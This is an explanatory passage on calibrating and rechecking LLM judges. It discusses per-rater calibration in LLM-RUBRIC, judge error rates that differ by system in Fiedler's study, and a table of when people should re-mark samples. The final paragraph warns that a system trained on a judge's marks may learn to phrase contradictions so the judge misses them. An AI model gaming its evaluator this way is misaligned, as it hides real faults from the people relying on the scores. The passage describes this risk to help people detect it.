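People don't all use a scale the same way, so no single judge can match every rater. Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2024) adjust a model's answers to each rater in *LLM-RUBRIC*. They had 24 trained raters answer nine questions about conversations with technical support chatbots. Eight questions covered qualities such as conciseness and the choice of citations. For the ninth, raters estimated how satisfied the user would be, on a scale from 1 to 4.

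The method has three steps:

1. GPT-3.5 answers the same nine questions about a conversation, giving a probability for each possible answer.
2. A small neural network takes all these probabilities as its input. Some of its weights are the same for every rater, and others belong to one rater.
3. The network learns to predict the marks each rater gave. For a new conversation, it can then predict what any of those raters would say.

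Hashemi and colleagues trained the network on 741 sets of marks for simulated conversations and tested it on 223 real ones. When GPT-3.5 answered the satisfaction question directly, its typical error was 0.90 points, worse than the 0.82 from guessing the average every time. The network's error was 0.42. Removing the weights for individual raters raised it to 0.60, and no other design choice made as much difference.

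The size of the gain is uncertain. On the simulated conversations, the network's error was less than half that of guessing the average, which should imply a correlation of almost 0.9 with the raters' marks, but the reported correlation is 0.40. The two figures may come from different groupings of the data.

For yes-or-no items, a simpler version would estimate one threshold for each rater. If the model estimates a 70% chance that an answer is helpful, a lenient rater might say yes and a strict one no. Separate thresholds make sense for helpfulness, where both raters could be right, but would be a mistake for correctness, because a network fitted to a rater who overlooks contradictions would learn to miss them too.

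Hashemi and colleagues stress that their predictions are not the truth about a text, and someone still has to decide whose predicted marks count. They suggest averaging the predicted marks of a group of trusted raters. Lawyers searching through documents might instead read any that at least one of those raters would have marked as relevant.

### When to repeat the check

A judge's error rates can differ from one system to the next, even on the same questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had model judges mark two models' answers to biology questions with known solutions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with a single shared set of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

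This happened because the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. PPI++, with a separate human-marked sample for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each system with intervals, and weakening the conclusion when those rates are poor or clearly differ between systems.

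How much human work a new check takes depends on what has changed.

| Change | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| A new judge model or a new prompt | Run the new judge on the answers that people have already marked |
| A new system, or a new version of one | Have people mark a sample of its answers |
| New topics, kinds of source or users | Have people mark a sample of the new answers |
| New wording or a new ruling for an item | Have people mark the old sample again on that item, then rerun the judge with the new rule |

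A change in how often a fault occurs doesn't by itself require a new check of the judge. Lee and colleagues show that the correction based on sensitivity and specificity still works if the judge's error rates on faulty and sound answers stay the same. The method that adds a difference to the human rate needs a new sample, because it assumes that the checked answers resemble the rest.

The team should also repeat the check if developers have been using the judge's marks to improve the system. Hashemi and colleagues warn that texts may then increasingly be written to score well. A system could learn to phrase contradictions in ways that the judge misses. Its reported error rate would then fall without any improvement in its answers, and only new human marks would reveal the missed contradictions.
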